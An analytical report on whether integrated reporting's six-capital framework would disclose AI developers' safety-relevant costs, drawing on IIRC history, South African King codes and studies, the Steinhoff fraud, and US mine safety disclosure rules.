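# Multi-capital reporting for AI developers: what integrated reporting's six capitals can and cannot disclose

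## Integrated reporting and its six capitals

Integrated reporting is a method by which a company explains, in one concise document, how it creates, preserves or erodes value over time. It is distinctive in covering five resources besides money: physical plant, organisational knowledge, people, relationships with outsiders, and nature. It calls all six resources capitals. A capital is a stock of something valuable that an organisation uses or affects, and that its activities can increase, decrease or transform.

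Frontier developers, which train some of the most capable AI models, mostly report on their products. With a new model they tend to publish benchmark results, which are scores on standard test problems, and a system card, which covers the model's capabilities, hazard testing and safeguards. Some also publish a risk report, in which they make a case for how much serious harm their models could cause with those safeguards in place. Much of this material is capability reporting, which describes what a model can do. Far less of it covers what the developer used up in building the model. In a given year, a company might lose its most experienced safety researchers, halve its testing time or use up a regulator's goodwill, and its benchmark table would look the same. These are safety-relevant costs, meaning losses or added risks from developing a model that affect whether people can build and use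 it safely. Whether integrated reporting would disclose them depends on its rules, which are narrower than its list of six capitals suggests.

### From the 2013 text to the IFRS Foundation

The International Integrated Reporting Council (IIRC), a coalition of regulators, investors, companies, standard setters, accountants and non-governmental organisations, issued the Integrated Reporting Framework in December 2013. The framework drew on more than 350 responses from around the world, according to FM Magazine's *IIRC releases International Integrated Reporting Framework*. The council began in 2010, and John Flower's *The International Integrated Reporting Council* (2015) traces its origin to a project of the Prince of Wales and the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), which both promote accounting for sustainability. Companies use the GRI's guidelines to report their economic, environmental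 and social effects. In 2011 the council expected the integrated report to replace a company's other reports, but by 2013 it had dropped the idea. A company may now publish the report alone, put it at the front of a longer document, or use it as an entry point to material elsewhere. An AI developer that adopted integrated reporting would therefore go on publishing system cards alongside its integrated report.

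Around 2,500 businesses in over 70 countries had applied the framework by 2021, according to IIRC's *Analysis of Consultation Draft Feedback* (2021). The council revised the text that January, after consulting 1,470 people in 55 jurisdictions. The revised version, IIRC's *International &lt;IR&gt; Framework* (2021), covers reporting periods from January 2022 onwards and is still current. Most of the changes are small, as the side-by-side text in IIRC's *International &lt;IR&gt; Framework 2013/2021 comparison* shows. The new text mostly refers to value creation, preservation or erosion instead of just value creation, which makes it a little harder for a company to treat its report as a list of gains. The council also tightened the rules for boards, which can now omit their statement of responsibility for the report only if there is a legal obstacle to making it. Under the 2013 text, a board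 could leave the statement out if it explained why and promised one by the company's third integrated report.

In June 2021 the council merged with the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board, which wrote industry-specific disclosure standards for investors. In August 2022 the merged body became part of the IFRS Foundation, which writes the accounting standards that more than 140 jurisdictions require (IAS Plus, *IFRS Foundation and Value Reporting Foundation complete consolidation*, 2022). The IFRS Foundation (2022) announced that its two boards, one for accounting and one for sustainability disclosure, had taken joint charge of the framework, which remained voluntary. *Integrated reporting articulating a future path* (IFRS Foundation, 2022) sets out a plan to offer the framework as a resource for companies and to bring its concepts into the boards' own standards.

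The IFRS Foundation's general sustainability standard, IFRS S1, borrows the idea of resources and relationships that a company depends on and affects. According to the foundation's *Meeting summary* (2026), 41 jurisdictions have decided, or are deciding, how to adopt its sustainability board's standards. The summary records the last session of the advisory council on integrated reporting, whose remit then moved to the foundation's main advisory council. By then, the number of companies reporting under the integrated reporting framework had grown by about 20% since 2022, and 1,225 Japanese companies had published what they called integrated reports in 2025. One group of members wanted the foundation's two boards to run a joint project on AI, both as a tool for preparing and reading reports and as a topic in its own right. The chair presented the handover as a success. *From institutional integration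 to institutional demise* (2024), an academic study of how the International Integrated Reporting Council (IIRC) ended, is less flattering and concludes that the IIRC's lasting legacy may lie in what it left out of corporate reporting.

### The six capitals

Paragraph 2.15 of the framework contains the descriptions that the table condenses. The AI examples are illustrations and do not come from the IIRC.

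| Capital | What it covers | Examples at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | Funds available for producing goods or services, whether from debt, equity, grants, operations or investments | Proceeds of a share sale; subscription income |
| Manufactured | Man-made physical objects: buildings, equipment, infrastructure | Data centres and their chips, including chips that the developer rents |
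| Intellectual | Knowledge-based intangibles of the organisation: patents, copyrights, software and licences, along with its systems, procedures and tacit knowledge | Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model); the procedure for testing a model before release |
| Human | People's competencies, experience and motivation, including their support for the organisation's governance, approach to risk and ethical values | The skill of safety researchers, and their readiness to report a bad test result |
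| Social and relationship | Shared norms, the trust of outsiders, reputation, and the social licence to operate, meaning public acceptance of the business | A regulator's trust; a habit among rival developers of warning one another about new hazards |
| Natural | Air, water, land, minerals, forests, biodiversity and the health of ecosystems | Cooling water for data centres; the air that receives power-station emissions |

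Intellectual, human, and social and relationship capital overlap, and Flower thought one could reasonably class a workforce's knowledge as either of the first two. The IFRS Foundation's *Integrated reporting FAQs* distinguish the three by who holds them. The organisation holds intellectual capital, its workers hold human capital, and the organisation and its outside partners both hold social and relationship capital. For example, when an employee who wrote a protocol for probing a model for dangerous knowledge leaves, the organisation keeps the protocol, which is intellectual capital, but loses the employee's knack for noticing that a model is behaving oddly under test, which is human capital.

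Two of the capitals are defined more broadly than their names suggest. Human capital includes whether staff support the company's way of managing risk. If a developer's safety team loses confidence in the release process, the developer's human capital falls even if nobody resigns. Social and relationship capital includes norms and institutions that no single company owns. A developer that breaks an informal understanding with its rivals about testing before release may keep its reputation but still weaken a norm they all relied on.

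A company need not organise its report under these six headings or use the word "capital". Under paragraphs 2.17 to 2.19, the list is a checklist to keep a company from overlooking a resource that it uses or affects. A company may leave out capitals that matter too little to it. This flexibility suits AI, where safety knowledge does not obviously belong in the same category as a chatbot's trademark. It could also make two developers' reports hard to compare even if both follow the framework, since the IIRC did not prescribe indicators or methods of measurement either.

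### Inputs, activities, outputs, outcomes

The framework's model of a business has four steps. A company draws on capitals as inputs. Its business activities convert them into outputs, which are its products, services, and any by-products and waste. Activities and outputs then lead to outcomes, which are their effects on the capitals, both inside the company and outside it. One year's outcomes help determine the inputs available in the next.

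The IIRC's simplest illustration of one capital turning into another is an employer paying for a staff training course. The employer's financial capital falls, and its human capital rises because the employees become more capable. Even in this simple case, the effects depend on whose perspective is taken. The trainer's financial capital rises by the amount of the fee, and social capital may rise too if the employees use their new skills to help a community organisation. The employer and employees may also disagree about what the course was worth, and so about whether value increased overall.

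The 2021 text uses a carmaker to illustrate the difference between outputs and outcomes. The output is cars with combustion engines. The good outcomes include profits, dividends and local taxes, which add to financial capital, and a stronger brand, which adds to social and relationship capital. The bad outcomes include fossil fuel depletion and dirtier air, which reduce natural capital, and public concern about health and the environment, which weakens the company's social licence to operate. The carmaker therefore reports both a gain and a loss in social and relationship capital, and does not have to net them off.

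A benchmark score describes an output, as top speed describes a car. The hazard tests in a system card mostly describe the output too, since they measure what the model could help somebody do. A risk report comes closer to describing outcomes because the developer estimates harm in the world. But it covers harm from the models, and includes a decline in the developer's own staff or procedures only as far as it affects that estimate.

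If a developer brings a release forward by a month, the inputs of funds, chips, electricity and staff time stay much the same, and the output may be the same model with the same scores, but the outcomes differ. Financial capital rises sooner. Some testers may feel that they signed off on unfinished work, which is a loss of human capital, and a testing method that needed the extra month stays half-built, which is a loss of intellectual capital compared with the original plan. Under the framework, a company describes its key outcomes and gives increases and decreases in the capitals equal consideration. In principle, an account by capitals would therefore expose this kind of decision, while a table of scores would not.

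### What a company must report, and what it may leave out

Several rules affect what the company publishes after that decision, and the most important concerns the intended reader. Under paragraph 1.7, an integrated report's primary purpose is to explain value creation to providers of financial capital, including current and future shareholders, lenders and other creditors. Employees, customers, local communities, regulators and policymakers may also benefit from reading it, but the company has no duty to meet the information needs of them all.

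An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the organisation causing it. Under paragraphs 2.7 and 2.8, a company reports externalities when they are material to its ability to create value for itself, on the reasoning that harm to others may eventually lead to lost customers, wary suppliers or new legal requirements. The report's boundary can likewise extend to a supplier's labour practices, or to emissions from products after their sale, if these affect the company's prospects. An AI developer could therefore have to discuss the working conditions of contractors who label its training data, though it neither employs them nor controls the firm that does.

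Paragraph 2.5 gives a second basis for reporting effects on others, and it may be the more useful one for AI. The IIRC reasoned that investors also care about value for others when it relates to a stated objective of the organisation, such as an explicit social purpose, that affects their assessments. A public benefit corporation has such an objective by its legal form. It is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. If a developer has declared that it exists to make AI safe, its effects on safety become relevant to the report even where the financial consequence is unclear, provided that this purpose affects investors' assessments.

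Under paragraph 1.11, a company need not calculate the value it has created or eroded, or quantify its effects on all the capitals. Under paragraph 5.8, it need not give enough detail for anyone to work out its net effect on the world's stock of capitals. The IFRS Foundation's FAQs give sensible reasons for this. Gains and losses in different capitals seldom cancel exactly, different people see them differently, and adding them up would require a common unit that may not exist. The company must still explain the important trade-offs, including those between capitals it owns and capitals that belong to others or to nobody. A developer could comply by writing that faster release had strengthened its finances and strained its testing staff, without stating which effect was larger.

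Paragraph 1.17 also exempts a company from a requirement if reliable information is unavailable, if the law forbids disclosure, or if disclosing material information would cause significant competitive harm. Paragraph 1.18 requires the company to describe what it has omitted and why in the first two cases, but does not mention competitive harm. For that case, the IIRC's guidance is to describe the matter in general terms. In its FAQs, the IFRS Foundation goes further and says that a company should note the omission and its reasons, and should not use commercial sensitivity as a pretext. But this advice is on a website and is not part of the framework, which contains the exemption. The exemption matters a good deal for AI developers, because the details that outsiders would most want for judging safety (how the developer trained the model, how much computing power went into testing, which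 safeguards failed) are often details that a competitor would want too.

Other provisions encourage disclosure. A company may not exclude a matter because it does not want to address it or does not know how. Under paragraph 4.27, it ordinarily reports its approach to risks that could have extreme consequences and are fundamental to its ability to continue creating value, even if their probability is quite small. It is doubtful, though, that increases and decreases in stocks of capital can represent a catastrophe well. As one way to make a report more trustworthy, the IIRC recommended but did not require independent assurance, in which an outside party checks that the information is reliable.

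None of these rules requires a company to be listed on a stock market. The IIRC wrote the framework mainly for for-profit private-sector companies of any size, and public bodies and charities can adapt it. An unlisted developer still has investors and lenders and could publish an integrated report, but it would be doing so voluntarily unless a regulator or shareholder required it.

### Material to whom?

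Accountants use the term materiality for the test of what is important enough to include in a report. Under financial materiality, a report includes information that could affect investors' decisions about the company. Under impact materiality, it includes information about significant effects on people, society or the environment, even if they don't affect the company. Some regimes apply both tests, which is called double materiality. Integrated reporting falls on the financial side because, under paragraph 3.17 of the framework, a company discloses matters that substantively affect its ability to create value over the short, medium and long term. GRI reports, by contrast, serve many kinds of stakeholder. *A critical reflection on the future of financial, intellectual capital* (De Villiers and Sharma, 2017) compares the two systems and concludes that integrated reports are unlikely to provide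 all the information in GRI-type reports.

If criminals use a developer's model to defraud several thousand people, the victims' losses are enough to satisfy impact materiality. Financial materiality depends on how the fraud affects the developer. If the police trace the fraud to the model and newspapers report it, the developer faces lawsuits, new rules and cancelled contracts, which investors need to know about. If nobody identifies the model, the developer may have nothing to report on financial grounds, even though the harm to the victims is just as great.

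Members of the IFRS Foundation's advisory council think this contrast is overstated. At the April 2026 meeting, one group called the choice between single and double materiality a false dichotomy that gets in the way of good reporting, since financial materiality, properly understood, already covers long time horizons and many kinds of risk. Another group pointed out that under IFRS S1 a company's impacts create risks and opportunities for the company itself. This is a fair description of harm that eventually affects the company that caused it, as an oil spill usually does. It is less convincing for harm that is slow, spread thinly over many people, or caused jointly by several developers, none of whom can be singled out. Much of what worries people about AI is harm of this kind.

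Both sides of this dispute can use the capitals. A report can describe how a change in trust or clean water affects the company, or how large the change was. The Capitals Coalition's *Towards a Conceptual Framework for Sustainability Reporting* takes the wider view and assesses sustainability by impacts on all capitals. The IIRC's 2011 discussion paper had leaned the same way, referring to resources on which "the organization and society depend".

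### Flower's charge and Adams's reply

In the article, subtitled *A story of failure*, Flower argued that the council had set out to promote sustainability accounting but abandoned it between 2011 and 2013. He objected that the framework defines value as value for investors, not for society, and does not require a firm to report harm it inflicts on outsiders, including the environment, if the harm has no later effect on the firm. Flower follows the text closely. Paragraph 2.4 distinguishes value for the organisation from value for others, but paragraph 2.5 includes value for others only to the extent that investors have an interest in it. He blamed the council's membership. Half of its 40 original members were qualified accountants, and the profession and multinational companies together dominated it. In his view, the people whose position the project threatened had taken control of it. In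 a later book chapter, he added that the council was also motivated by its need for companies to accept its proposals. Any voluntary scheme for AI developers would face the same pressure.

Ian Thomson (2015), in *But does sustainability need capitalism or an integrated report*, largely agreed with Flower, but Carol Adams (2015), in *The International Integrated Reporting Council: A call to action*, did not. Adams argued that managers who have to explain how their business uses and affects six capitals may begin to think further ahead and more broadly about value, and may bring sustainability into planning and strategy, whereas a separate report for outsiders would not change their decisions. Adams called on academics to help develop new forms of accounting to realise this potential. The disagreement is narrower than the subtitles suggest, because Adams had already identified the question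 of value to whom as critical, as Pro Bono Australia's *The Meaning of 'Value' in Integrated Reporting* (2013) reported.

Flower is right about the wording of the rules, and the 2021 revision did not change that. The IIRC added the example of the carmaker and air pollution but left paragraphs 2.5, 2.7 and 3.17 as they were, so companies still select what to report according to investors' interests. His prediction that the framework would have little impact on reporting practice because it lacked force is less convincing. Thousands of companies have adopted it voluntarily, although the number of reports, many of them self-declared, does not show whether those companies disclose harm to outsiders. Adams's case is about how managers behave after some years of reporting in this way, so it cannot be settled by reading the framework. It has to be tested with evidence from companies that have long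 used integrated reporting, and some of the most experienced are in South Africa.

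## South Africa: integrated reports by listed companies

Integrated reports became normal in South Africa earlier than almost anywhere else. Companies on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange (JSE) began publishing them around 2010, about three years before the IIRC issued its framework, so researchers have had time to study what the reports contain and how companies with better reports perform. Adams's hope that reporting would change what managers do is harder to test. Investors may not use a published report, and even if they do, the company may not behave any differently. There is less evidence about whether investors use the reports than about whether companies publish them, and even less about whether the reports change company behavior.

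### How the King codes gained force

The practice began with the King codes, corporate governance codes named after Mervyn King, a former judge who chaired the committee behind them and later chaired the IIRC. According to the South African Institute of Chartered Accountants' guide *The ISSB specifies the ‘what’, King V specifies the ‘how’* (2026), King I (1994) introduced the idea that boards have duties to people other than shareholders, and King II (2002) added sustainability reporting. The third code, the Institute of Directors in Southern Africa's *King Report on Governance III* (2009), introduced integrated reporting. Each year, a company was to put its financial results in perspective by also reporting its good and bad effects on the economic life of its community, and how it planned to increase the good effects and reduce the bad. This duty is broader than the one the IIRC later wrote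 into its framework, where effects on outsiders count mainly if they matter to investors.

The codes are voluntary, but the JSE built King III into its listing rules. According to the accounting network RSM, a listed company had to issue an integrated report for financial years starting on or after 1 March 2010, or explain why it had not. KPMG's *Corporate Governance and King III* (2016) calls this approach, known as "apply or explain", more flexible than the British "comply or explain", under which a London-listed company states its compliance with a code's principles and explains any departure from the detailed provisions. A South African board could adopt another practice it thought better for the company, and give its reasons, without admitting to a breach.

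The exchange made some parts of King III compulsory. In Mondo Visione's *JSE And IoDSA Collaborate On Corporate Governance Guidelines* (2013), the Institute of Directors' chief executive gave examples, all about the structure of the board: separate people as chair and chief executive, the membership of the audit committee, and a policy on appointing directors. Companies had to comply with these rules, but they could omit an integrated report if they explained why. Academic papers often describe South African integrated reporting as mandatory, which is a slight exaggeration.

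Large companies seldom opted out. SAICA notes that South African courts treat the King principles as evidence of the standard of care that directors owe, so a board that ignores them takes a legal risk as well as a reputational one. Since 2017 the exchange has also required listed companies to disclose how they apply the code. The current rule, given in a JSE (2026) document on amendments to the listing requirements, requires annual reports to disclose how companies implement the code, though they may do so through a web link. *King V* (Kleitman, 2026), a lawyer's comparison of the code with company law and the listing rules, makes the same distinction as in 2013: a company must disclose its position on the whole code but must follow only some of it.

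The code covers organisations of every kind, including private companies and charities, but the exchange's rules apply only to listed ones. A similar listing rule in the United States would cover Anthropic, whose shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026, and SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 and owns the AI developer xAI. It would not cover OpenAI, which is private.

### What the latest code says

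The Institute of Directors in South Africa's *King V Code on Corporate Governance for South Africa 2025* (2025) applies to financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026. The approach is now "apply and explain", which means that an organisation that claims to follow the code must apply all 13 principles and explain any recommended practice it has changed or not adopted. Its board must also state whether, in its opinion, this has produced four outcomes: an ethical culture, performance and value creation, prudent control, and legitimacy. The institute reasons that adopting the recommended practices is not enough to claim good governance, but the statement it requires is still the board's assessment of its own work.

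King V recommends an integrated report at least once a year. It also settles, for South Africa, whom a report should serve. Under paragraph 26, the board should ensure that sustainability information covers both matters that could significantly affect the organisation's finances and the organisation's significant effects on stakeholders, the economy, society and the environment. This is double materiality, and it answers Flower's main objection more directly than the 2021 revision of the framework did. However, a company may present this information in an integrated report, in several reports, or both. It could write its integrated report for investors and describe harm to outsiders in a separate sustainability report, which would satisfy the code but defeat much of the purpose of integration.

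The day before publication of the new code, the law firm Bowmans predicted in *South Africa* (2025) that the code would replace the "six capitals" with "resources and relationships". The final text mostly uses the new phrase, with the same meaning, but still refers in places to "the capitals". A change to company law may matter more. According to SAICA, the government is reviewing amendments to the Companies Act that would make sustainability reporting compulsory.

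### What the reports contain

The largest companies publish integrated reports and mention most of the capitals in them. For *Disclosure of the six capitals in strategy, risk and performance sections* (2025), Steenkamp, Maroun and colleagues read 240 integrated reports, one a year from 2013 to 2020 for each of 30 large JSE companies. They scored those three sections of each report for detail, from 0 to 3. A section earned 1 for naming a strategy, risk or performance measure, 2 for adding either a description or company-specific results, and 3 for adding both. They also recorded which of the six capitals each section mentioned.

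Average scores for detail were 2.53 for strategy, 2.45 for risk and 2.36 for performance. Risk sections improved most, from 2.10 in 2013 to 2.73 in 2020. The average strategy section covered 5.19 of the six capitals and the average risk section 5.25, but the average performance section covered only 4.63, so companies were more likely to mention a capital when describing their plans and risks than when reporting what had happened. Every performance section mentioned financial capital, but only 55% mentioned natural capital, the lowest share of the six.

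Coverage of human capital, which would include a developer's safety staff, was erratic. The share of performance sections that covered it rose from 63% in 2013 to 80% in 2014 and 2015, fell to 63% in 2016, and then climbed steeply. The sample was the same 30 companies throughout, and their employees are unlikely to have become less important to performance in 2016. A reader tracking a company's workforce over time would have found gaps.

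Steenkamp and colleagues scored the text of reports, so their method can't establish their conclusion that companies are increasingly adopting a multi-capital approach to decisions and operations. If a company wrote that it had trained 400 engineers in safety procedures and described the course, it would score well whether or not the training took place or did any good. The researchers acknowledge this problem, warning that reporting and behaviour may differ materially, either through error or because companies manage the impression they give. They call for research on assurance.

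A second study, *Disclosing value creation in integrated reports according to the six capitals* (Pigatto, Cinquini and colleagues, 2023), set a harder test by measuring how far companies had worked the capitals into their explanations, as opposed to listing them. It scored the 2016 reports of 184 listed companies, 72 of them South African, from 0 to 5 on nine items. Six were parts of the report, such as governance, the business model and the outlook. The other three were principles: materiality, relationships with stakeholders, and how well the report connected its different kinds of information.

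MTN, a mobile phone operator, for example, scored 5 for its business model because it set out inputs, outcomes and trade-offs for each capital and compared them with the previous year. Pick n Pay, a supermarket chain, scored 2. Its report had a diagram titled "how we create value" and general remarks about good products and prices, but did not say which capitals the business used or how it affected them.

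Companies scored an average of 31.05 out of 45, with totals from 13 to 43. Outlook was by far the weakest item, at 2.24 out of 5. Few companies explained how they expected long-term trends to affect their capitals, or their capitals to affect those trends. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use the method on AI, where many of the harms people worry about are in the future.

The regional averages contain a surprise.

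| Region | Companies | Total (of 45) | Governance (of 5) | Performance (of 5) | Outlook (of 5) | Connectivity (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 72 | 32.36 | 4.65 | 3.93 | 2.44 | 2.96 |
| Europe | 51 | 32.88 | 3.69 | 4.10 | 2.41 | 3.55 |
| Australasia, including Japan and South Korea | 53 | 27.53 | 3.70 | 4.28 | 1.91 | 3.17 |
| Americas | 8 | 30.88 | 4.13 | 4.25 | 1.50 | 3.88 |

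South African companies had the best scores for governance, the subject of the King codes, and the worst for performance and for connecting information. Their total scores were about level with those of European companies, although Europe had no equivalent of the King rule. The comparison is rough because Pigatto and colleagues drew their sample from a database of example reports. This probably raised every region's scores, especially Europe's, since its companies had chosen to follow the framework. Even so, the comparison gives little reason to think that an apply-or-explain rule makes reports better overall, though the rule seems to make them common and to make companies good at describing their boards.

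### Liquidity, firm value and investment

The best-known evidence on investors comes from a 2017 study by Mary Barth, Steven Cahan, Li Chen and Elmar Venter. Earlier work had linked better integrated reports to higher firm value. To examine why, the four researchers used private data from the accounting firm EY, which rates the reports of large JSE companies. They considered two explanations. Better information might make investors keener to trade the shares, or willing to accept a lower return on them. Alternatively, preparing a good report might help managers make better decisions, so that the company earned more cash.

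Their summary for the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) gives some support to both. Companies with better reports had more liquid shares, which investors could trade more easily without moving the price. But the researchers found no relation between report quality and the cost of capital, the return that investors demand for putting money into a company. Companies with better reports also had higher expected future cash flows, and the cash did later arrive. They also invested more efficiently, in that their spending on new assets was closer to what their growth prospects justified. These results held after the researchers allowed for the quality of a company's accounting and whether it published a separate social responsibility report.

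The liquidity result is reasonable evidence that investors use the reports, or at least prefer companies that write good ones. Evidence on the cost of capital is mixed. UNSW BusinessThink's *Integrated thinking pays off* describes a later study of strategic reports, a related format in which companies discuss their business model, strategy and main risks alongside their results. The study found higher liquidity and a lower cost of capital where the reports were better.

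The results for cash flow and investment are the closest thing here to evidence that companies behave differently, but the evidence that integrated reporting causes the difference is much weaker. In *CFOs, take note*, an article for South African finance chiefs, Barth, Cahan and colleagues write that integrated reporting "improves" firm value and cash flows. The Chartered Institute of Management Accountants helped fund the research. The 2017 study shows only that companies with better reports tend to have better results. A well-run company probably has good internal data, competent managers and a finance department with time to spare, all of which would help it write a good report and invest sensibly. Controlling for accounting quality removes part of this problem, but nobody has a good measure of how well a company is run.

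The South African rule partly reduces the problem. Where reporting is voluntary, companies with good news may be the ones that choose to report, but nearly every large company on the JSE reports. Companies still choose how much effort to put into their reports, and the EY ratings measure the result. The rule also took effect for all listed companies at about the same time, so there is no comparison group of similar JSE companies outside it. Stronger causal evidence on disclosure comes from mine safety rather than integrated reports.

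More efficient investment is good for shareholders, and it is the kind of improvement one would hope for from the IIRC's framework. But it does not show whether a company does less harm to outsiders. An AI developer could spend its money on data centres very efficiently and still halve its testing time.

### Weak results and longer reports

Gaia Melloni, Ariela Caglio and Paolo Perego (2017), in *Saying more with less?*, examined whether early adopters' integrated reports were concise, complete and balanced, as the framework requires. Companies with weak financial results wrote longer, less readable and more optimistic reports. Companies with poor social performance also wrote less readable reports, with less information about sustainability. The researchers interpret this as impression management, the use of reporting to influence how outsiders see a company.

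These findings fit impression management much better than an innocent explanation. A bad year takes longer to explain than a good one, and the explanation may be complicated, but that accounts for only part of the pattern. It does not explain why companies would adopt a more cheerful tone after a bad year or give less information about a poor social record. Integrated reports are therefore a poor source on the harms that interest outsiders most, because the companies with the most to disclose produced vaguer reports.

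If weak performance leads to bad reports, then good reports will tend to accompany good performance even if reporting has no effect on how managers run the company. This could explain some of the association that Barth and her co-authors found. Scoring systems that give points for detail, like the one Steenkamp and colleagues used, can also reward padding. The framework asks for a concise document, but the 2016 reports that Pigatto and colleagues studied averaged 158 pages.

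### Steinhoff

Steinhoff, a furniture and household goods retailer based in Stellenbosch, published integrated reports in the years before its collapse. They described a profitable group expanding quickly by buying other retailers in South Africa and abroad. On 5 December 2017 the company announced that it had found accounting irregularities and that its chief executive, Markus Jooste, had resigned. Its shares lost more than 60% of their value the next day.

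The company hired the accounting firm PwC to investigate, and published an overview of the findings in March 2019. PwC found fictitious or irregular transactions worth about €6.5 billion between 2009 and 2017. A small group of former executives and outsiders had arranged deals with companies that looked independent but had close links to them. Income from these deals often went to struggling parts of the business as "contributions", which made those parts look healthier than they were. In many cases the group created backdated supporting documents.

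Integrated reporting is supposed to connect a company's financial results to its strategy and its other resources, but Steinhoff's results were false. The contributions hid the failure of particular businesses, so any account of how well the strategy was working was wrong too. A careful reader might in principle have noticed profits that could not have come from the shops and their customers, and a good six-capital report should make that kind of comparison easier. But the people who knew most about the mismatch could also control what the company reported. Public warnings came from outside the company. German prosecutors searched Steinhoff offices in 2015, and in August 2017 the German magazine *Manager Magazin* reported that they were investigating its accounts. The company denied wrongdoing.

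Deloitte audited the financial statements in the reports and approved them without qualification up to the 2016 accounts, then refused to sign off the 2017 accounts without further investigation. Such an audit provides no assurance on the rest of an integrated report. Auditors read the accompanying text for conflicts with the accounts, so they would find no conflict in a description of a thriving retailer if the accounts also showed one.

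Most of the Steinhoff fraud happened while Johannesburg was the company's main exchange and King III was in force, and neither the code nor the integrated reports exposed it. It would be unfair to blame the reporting format for this. The IIRC did not design integrated reports to detect fraud, and backdated documents can deceive people who look much harder than an ordinary reader does. The full South African rules also stopped applying to Steinhoff when it moved its main listing to Frankfurt in December 2015.

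Steinhoff also points to a gap in the research. Steenkamp and colleagues chose the 30 largest companies on the exchange as of June 2021 and then read their reports back to 2013. Steinhoff had lost nearly all of its value by June 2021, so the sample leaves it out, along with any other large company that failed in the meantime. The rising scores for detail come from companies that survived, so they can't show whether the reports of companies heading for trouble looked any different.

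Steinhoff's profits probably received more outside checking than anything else in its reports. Information about the other capitals usually gets less checking than financial information. Under paragraph 125 of King V, the board decides what assurance to obtain where the law requires none, but the company must then disclose the assurance's level and scope. If a frontier developer reported that its safety researchers still had confidence in its release decisions, a financial audit would not test the claim, so the board would have to choose to pay someone to ask the researchers.

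## Mining: safety records in investor filings, and the Vale dam collapse

In the United States, only some mine owners have to include their safety records in filings to investors. This let economists test whether disclosure changes how companies behave, which was much harder in Johannesburg, where one rule applied to every listed company at about the same time. The American rule is far narrower than integrated reporting. It covers only harm to people who work in mines, which would come under human capital, and it does not let companies decide which facts matter enough to report. The Brazilian mining company Vale could choose some of what it published about its dams. It told investors that every dam had a certificate of stability, and in January 2019 one of them, at Brumadinho, collapsed and killed 270 people.

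### Section 1503

In April 2010 an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia. Condon notes in *Rules Would Require More Environmental Risk Disclosure in Mining* that the mine had received more than 600 citations for safety violations in the previous 18 months. A West Virginia senator responded by adding a mine safety provision to the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking reform bill Congress was drafting after the financial crisis.

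That provision, Section 1503, applies to companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Most of them have shares on a US exchange, though a company may also have to register because it has sold bonds to the public. The SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011) explains that a registered company that operates a mine, or has a subsidiary that does, must disclose certain violations, citations, orders, penalties, legal actions and deaths in its periodic reports. It must also file a separate Form 8-K when it receives one of the more serious orders, such as an imminent danger order, which an inspector issues to remove people from part of a mine where they could be killed at any moment. The company has four business days to file, according to Compliance Week, and must give the type of order, the date it arrived, and the mine's name and location.

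The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal inspectorate, already published all of these records on its website. Section 1503 made companies repeat them in documents that investors read.

### Mines inside and outside the rule

*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines belonging to SEC-registered owners with other American mines, before and after the rule, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that injuries fall from 10 to 7 a year at the average mine under the rule, and from 10 to 8 at the average mine outside it. A drop of 2 would probably have happened without the rule, so the rule's estimated effect is a further drop of 1. Because the records were already public, the estimate measures the added effect of putting them in financial reports.

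The study covered 151 SEC-registered mine owners, according to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*. At their mines, citations fell by about 11%, injuries by 13% and productivity by 0.9% relative to other mines. These figures come from *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, a summary by Chicago Booth, the business school where three of the four researchers worked. A conference version by Christensen and colleagues put the fall at about 11% for both citations and injuries.

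The number of citations depends partly on how hard inspectors look, so the researchers counted citations per hour of inspection. Mine operators report injuries themselves, and a company that now had to show its safety record to shareholders had a new reason to record a crushed finger as a minor cut. But citations, which inspectors issue, fell by a similar amount. Productivity also fell, which is much easier to explain if mines were spending more time on safety than if they were only hiding injuries.

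A more serious doubt is that the Upper Big Branch explosion, rather than the rule, may have caused some of the improvement. The method assumes that both groups of mines would have changed in the same way without the rule. But Massey Energy, which owned Upper Big Branch, was a listed company, so the disaster may have drawn the attention of journalists, inspectors and shareholders to listed owners in particular. CLEAR's *What do we know about the effectiveness of mine health and safety* (2021), a review funded by the US Labor Department, rated the study's causal evidence as moderate, meaning a good degree of confidence that the rule caused the effect. That rating seems about right, and the evidence is much better than the South African studies of integrated reporting could offer.

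Woody reports the researchers' view that whether the rule was worthwhile depends on how the safety gains compare with the lost output. She also raises two legal objections. First, she argues that using investor reports to bring about social change stretches the concept of materiality too far, because the information is there to benefit miners rather than shareholders. Second, the rule misses every mine whose owner is not registered with the SEC. The second objection is a fair criticism of the policy, though the study needed those uncovered mines as its comparison group.

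### Who reacts to the filings

The researchers say that repeating public safety data in SEC filings helped because investors had not looked it up themselves. They call the filings "the billboards of the financial community", and Chicago Booth suggests that investors may not have known about MSHA's data or may have found it hard to interpret. When a company disclosed an imminent danger order on Form 8-K, mutual funds' ownership of the company fell more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on MSHA's website. Funds that specialise in socially responsible investing reacted especially strongly. The median share-price reaction to a citation was 1.4 percentage points worse when the company also reported it on an 8-K. An earlier draft, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, gives a smaller figure for a different measure, an average fall of 0.39% in a company's value after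 it disclosed an imminent danger order.

By contrast, Olsen (2020), in *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures*, found that share prices did not react to coal companies' periodic safety disclosures. In most cases prices did not react to a single death in a mine either, and there was only limited evidence that they fell after accidents that killed several people. The two studies' results may differ because an 8-K arrives within days and covers one event, whereas a quarterly report gives totals for the past three months alongside the company's earnings, which investors care about more. If so, a yearly total of safety incidents in an AI developer's annual report would probably move its share price very little, and a prompt filing about one serious incident might move it more.

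The rule could also work without investors. American law requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify its quarterly and annual reports. Section 1503 requires those reports to include the citations for each mine, which gives people at headquarters who might never have opened MSHA's website a reason to ask why one mine has three times as many as another. Nobody has separated this effect from market pressure. The effect matters for AI because a developer's executives might respond to a document they have to sign even if its shareholders care only about revenue.

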